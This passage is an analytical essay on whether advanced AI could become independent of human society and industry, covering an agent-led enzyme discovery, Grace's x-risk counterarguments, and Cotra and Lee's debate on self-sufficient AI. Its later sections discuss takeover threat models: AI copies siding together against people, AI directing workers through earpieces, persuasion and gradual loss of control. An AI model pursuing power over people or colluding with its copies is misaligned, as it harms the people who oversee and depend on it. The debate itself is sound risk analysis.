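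The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, doubts that joining more minds will keep producing more intelligence. Groups also produce collective stupidity, and each unit of scientific effort already yields less than it used to. Holme raises the possibility that collective intelligence and collective stupidity are now in balance, in which case neither people nor AI agents would get much further. Holme also thinks researchers should stop basing predictions about AI on analogies with human society, since AI may develop quite differently.

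The history of Go gives an example of what Holme means. Beheim found that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and fell as many small communities merged into a few large ones. Players who can all see the same games settle on the same moves. Copies of a single model would start out far more alike than any group of Go players, so a collective of them might need deliberate differences in training or instructions to keep producing new ideas.

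### The enzyme search

A large group of copies has already tried to make a scientific discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a result from the AI company's new biology laboratory and credited the result to the company's model Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

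The team told the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours without human input, 949 agent sessions collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

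One agent made the discovery during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, in a virus that infects bacteria, and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report. In the technical paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that this matters because ordinary search programs find only the features their programmers specify in advance, and human experts, who notice other oddities, cannot read billions of sequences.

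The search supports part of Gray's picture. Copies of one model divided a huge job and checked one another's work, with no hiring or training. But using many copies seems to have helped mainly with coverage, since a single session made the key observation. One agent with enough time might have found the same pattern.

Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist from the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had found it first. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas*, Martínez Ron (2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. The team had not published the work. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's researchers had learned from his conversations with the model, and he announced that he would stop using it. Anthropic denies that its researchers did so.

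It remains unresolved whether the agents drew on the Copenhagen work. If they did not, they matched a human research team's finding in less than a day, much as Gray would have predicted. If they did, they completed only the last part of a human discovery.

In both cases the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Biologists had collected the sequences and catalogued the known systems that the agent compared with its pattern. Claude had also learned from human writing before the search began, so its success cannot show what a mind could do in isolation. Systems like Claude are also poor examples for step 3, the claim that a new AI would be cut off from civilization, because they learn from civilization's written knowledge.

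However, the agents could not finish the work from the database alone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes a biologist's objection that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic's scientists needed laboratory experiments to show that the virus's repeats produce separate short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system was for.

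## Whether an AI could do without human society and industry

Claude could leave the experiments to Anthropic's scientists because it was working inside a company that wanted the result. Any other AI would also need people to give it equipment, money and permission. Step 3 might therefore hold in a weaker form, in which a new AI could know a great deal and still lack the society and industry it would need to turn that knowledge into power.

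The most careful case for this comes from Grace (2022), who takes the danger of AI seriously. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, she looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. She concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern but that nobody has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

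### A genius in the Stone Age

Katja Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Most of Bob's advantages come from the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He can also coordinate with others better, through banks and instant messaging, while Alice has only an occasional meeting of tribes. Today's geniuses live much as Bob does. Grace infers that a machine merely as smart as a human, without a society to draw on, would achieve about as much as Alice.

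So far Grace has restated the argument from Gilligan's Island and added its conclusion. She then applies it to machines that are smarter than people. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. She estimates that anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman AI to produce better weapons than a whole society can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. An AI twice as smart as any person could perhaps earn more and buy a larger share of existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good.

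She allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten either. The first machine that can has overtaken everyone, though it is only slightly better than the best person. Mathematics may already be such a case, since Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. Bombs and chip factories are different because building them takes many people's labour as well as someone's best idea.

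Grace also points out that people get much of their power from their place in society, including whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them president. Humans could refuse to do any of this for an AI. An AI whose owners kept its earnings could do excellent work for years without becoming richer. Employers might also prefer a less capable worker whose motives they understood.

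However, she concedes a good deal on knowledge and cooperation. Some knowledge is hard to get from the internet because people pass it on by example or build it into machines, as when a factory's owner profits from its builders' ideas without having to know them. But her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. That would make them more competitive than one would expect from their individual intelligence. She also thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilizations probably could take over. Her argument is therefore mainly about the first, moderately superhuman systems, and it depends on these systems having few rights, having little money and not being trusted much.

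Seven weeks later, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that the question should be asked about later systems rather than the first such systems. They argue that people will keep building more capable AI because they want things that are hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease. Competition makes some goals harder, since a party trying to win an election may have to beat an opponent with its own powerful AI. Eventually, they argue, a system will be able to overpower humanity, even if earlier systems took ordinary jobs.

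This doesn't dispute Grace's account of power, only how long it will protect anyone. One reader objected that the ability an AI would need is also rising, because people will learn to control AI better and can use some systems to watch others. The reader compared this to a modern soldier, who could defeat far more ancient warriors than another ancient warrior could, but who can't take over the world alone today because everyone else's weapons have improved too. Even a military coup needs many soldiers who trust one another. AI systems might establish that trust more easily, especially if they were copies of one model, so much depends on whether they would side with one another against people.

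### How much faster thinking can speed up a project

Much of what Grace says about the Manhattan Project also applies to an AI with every right and privilege, because someone still has to do the physical work. A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that physical work which thinking cannot shorten takes up a share p of a project's time, and that an AI does everything else s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

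1/(p + (1 − p)/s).

The table is for an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people and a project that would take people ten years. The values of p are invented for illustration.

| Share of physical work (p) | Speed-up | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | 5 years |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 1 year |
| 0.02 | about 48 | 2.5 months |
| 0.005 | about 167 | 3 weeks |

Thinking faster soon stops helping, because the physical work still takes just as long. If physical work takes half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast thinker could only halve the total. To finish in weeks, as Bostrom imagined, the AI would need a project in which physical work took less than one percent of the original time.

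Yudkowsky's guess that thousandfold faster researchers might speed up AI progress fiftyfold implies that p is about 0.02. The guess, from his reply to Chollet for MIRI, assumes researchers who have computers but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology, so it does not apply to building chip factories. The formula also leaves out his point that researchers who thought that fast would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner, so p would shrink as they redesigned their work. A chip manufacturer has less freedom to do this, because the steps of making a chip must be done in order.

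Institutions cause some of the waiting. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that human and organizational change will set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps with computer simulations. Part of p therefore depends on policy, and an AI that ignored the law could avoid some of it, but it would still have to wait to find out what a drug does to a patient over five years.

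Physical work could also speed up if machines did it. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using present-day technology could build a copy of themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines might double the amount of physical labour in days. Binder, using data on American industry, also estimates that a fully automated economy would double in roughly a year. Doubling every year would multiply output a thousandfold in a decade, which is far faster than any economic growth in history but still much slower than Bostrom's timescale of weeks. The first stage would also depend entirely on human workers.

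### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, tries to define the point at which this dependence would end. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings to house the chips, and find substitutes when materials ran short. Being able to do all this in principle would not be enough, because if people still ran the power plants when they died, the AI systems might not be able to build robots in time to keep the electricity on.

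*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to do without humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

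Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits held them back, rather than any missing invention. He draws a similar lesson from Waymo's driverless cars. Their software handled about 99% of situations a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

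Lee thinks humanoid robots have harder problems. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. Cotra thinks today's robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could suddenly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee agrees that factories could make up for clumsy hands to some extent, for instance by putting bigger knobs on machines.

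The number of robots matters as well. Cotra suggests that manufacturers may be making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions. Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, and no robot ever wore out, there would be about ten million robots after ten years, more than 100 million during the fourteenth year, and more than a billion during the seventeenth. Cotra's forecast is therefore possible on her own assumptions, but it leaves little time to improve the hardware first. It also requires durable robots. If each one lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 100,000 would be working at a time in the tenth year.

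Events since January have supported Cotra's view on software. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March that AI systems were already starting to meet the predictions she had made two months before. That should influence Lee less than Cotra, because he already accepts that AI might be clever enough within ten years but doubts that the robots will be ready. Both would change their minds if humanoid robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and more reliable. Lee focuses on humanoids because he expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job and leave a person to carry the parts or fix the machine. As long as companies find that arrangement cheaper, AI will still need people.

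### A chip industry without its staff

In Cegłowski's Intel example, the engineers survive but lose their industry. Lee imagines the reverse, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, each know how to look after particular machines, including which settings prevent which faults, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

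Lee's "decades" is a guess, like "centuries" in Cegłowski's talk, and he says he does not know the industry well. But Lee's version is a better test for AI, which would inherit the factories along with the books. It suggests that tacit knowledge could be an obstacle even to a mind that had read everything and owned all the equipment.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do the Taiwanese technicians' jobs while the technicians are still there, because AI developers already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee wonders how much there is to gain, since the factories have presumably automated their routine tasks already and the remaining workers are there for the unusual ones. Cotra also answers that future systems may be able to learn such jobs for themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error.

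Her first answer seems stronger, because it does not require the AI to rediscover anything. But it also accepts much of what Cegłowski claimed, since the AI would become independent only after years inside human industry, learning from the people it was replacing. Trial and error would avoid those years of learning from people but could be slow, since each batch takes months and a fault may not show until the end. An AI with many factories could try many settings at once, but it would first need enough working chips to run on.

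Cotra also describes a route that avoids most of this industry. Very capable AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny machines that copy themselves, much as bacteria do. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in the 2017 MIRI reply. He argued that an AI able to design proteins to order could build its own molecular machinery, and asked what it would then need from the human economy.

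Bacteria copy themselves within hours from common elements, with no mines or chip factories, but it doesn't follow that anyone could soon design a version that builds computers. Lee compares this to flight, where engineers can build aeroplanes that are faster and larger than a bird but are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as one and lands on a branch. He expects that enough clever AI systems would eventually work out how to design self-copying machines that build computers, perhaps after decades. The systems would still need a human laboratory to make the first of these machines, so they would depend on people for a shorter time but not avoid that dependence altogether.

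### Surviving without people and gaining power among them

An AI that could not survive without people might still gain power over them. Dependence protects humanity much better against extinction than against a loss of control. As Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be destroying themselves as well. An AI that cared about its future would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive for as long as it needed them. (One that planned badly might kill them anyway.)

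Needing people would not prevent an AI from ruling them. Kings have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and a corporation could do nothing without its employees but still has far more power than any one of them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while humans carried out essential physical tasks. She and Lee discuss an extreme version in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

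The obstacles to gaining power in this way are mostly the social ones that Grace describes. An AI without property, wages or legal rights would find it harder to hire anyone, and people who distrusted it might refuse its offers. Cegłowski's cat argument is weak here because people, unlike cats, will do what a stranger wants in return for a salary. Grace also imagines AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote but speak so persuasively that there is a constant risk of people willingly handing them power. A gradual loss of control might not require persuasion. People could still own the whole economy on paper while AI systems made more and more of the decisions, until the owners could no longer get the results they wanted.

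Workers whom an AI could not replace would have some power, because they could stop working. To use it, they would have to know whom they were really working for and act together. Their number would also matter, because no AI could easily coerce or bribe millions of people in many different places. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Lee expects the number to stay high because the jobs are so scattered. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Cotra warns that if automation reduced the number to a few thousand, a small group of willing or captive helpers might be enough to keep an AI running.
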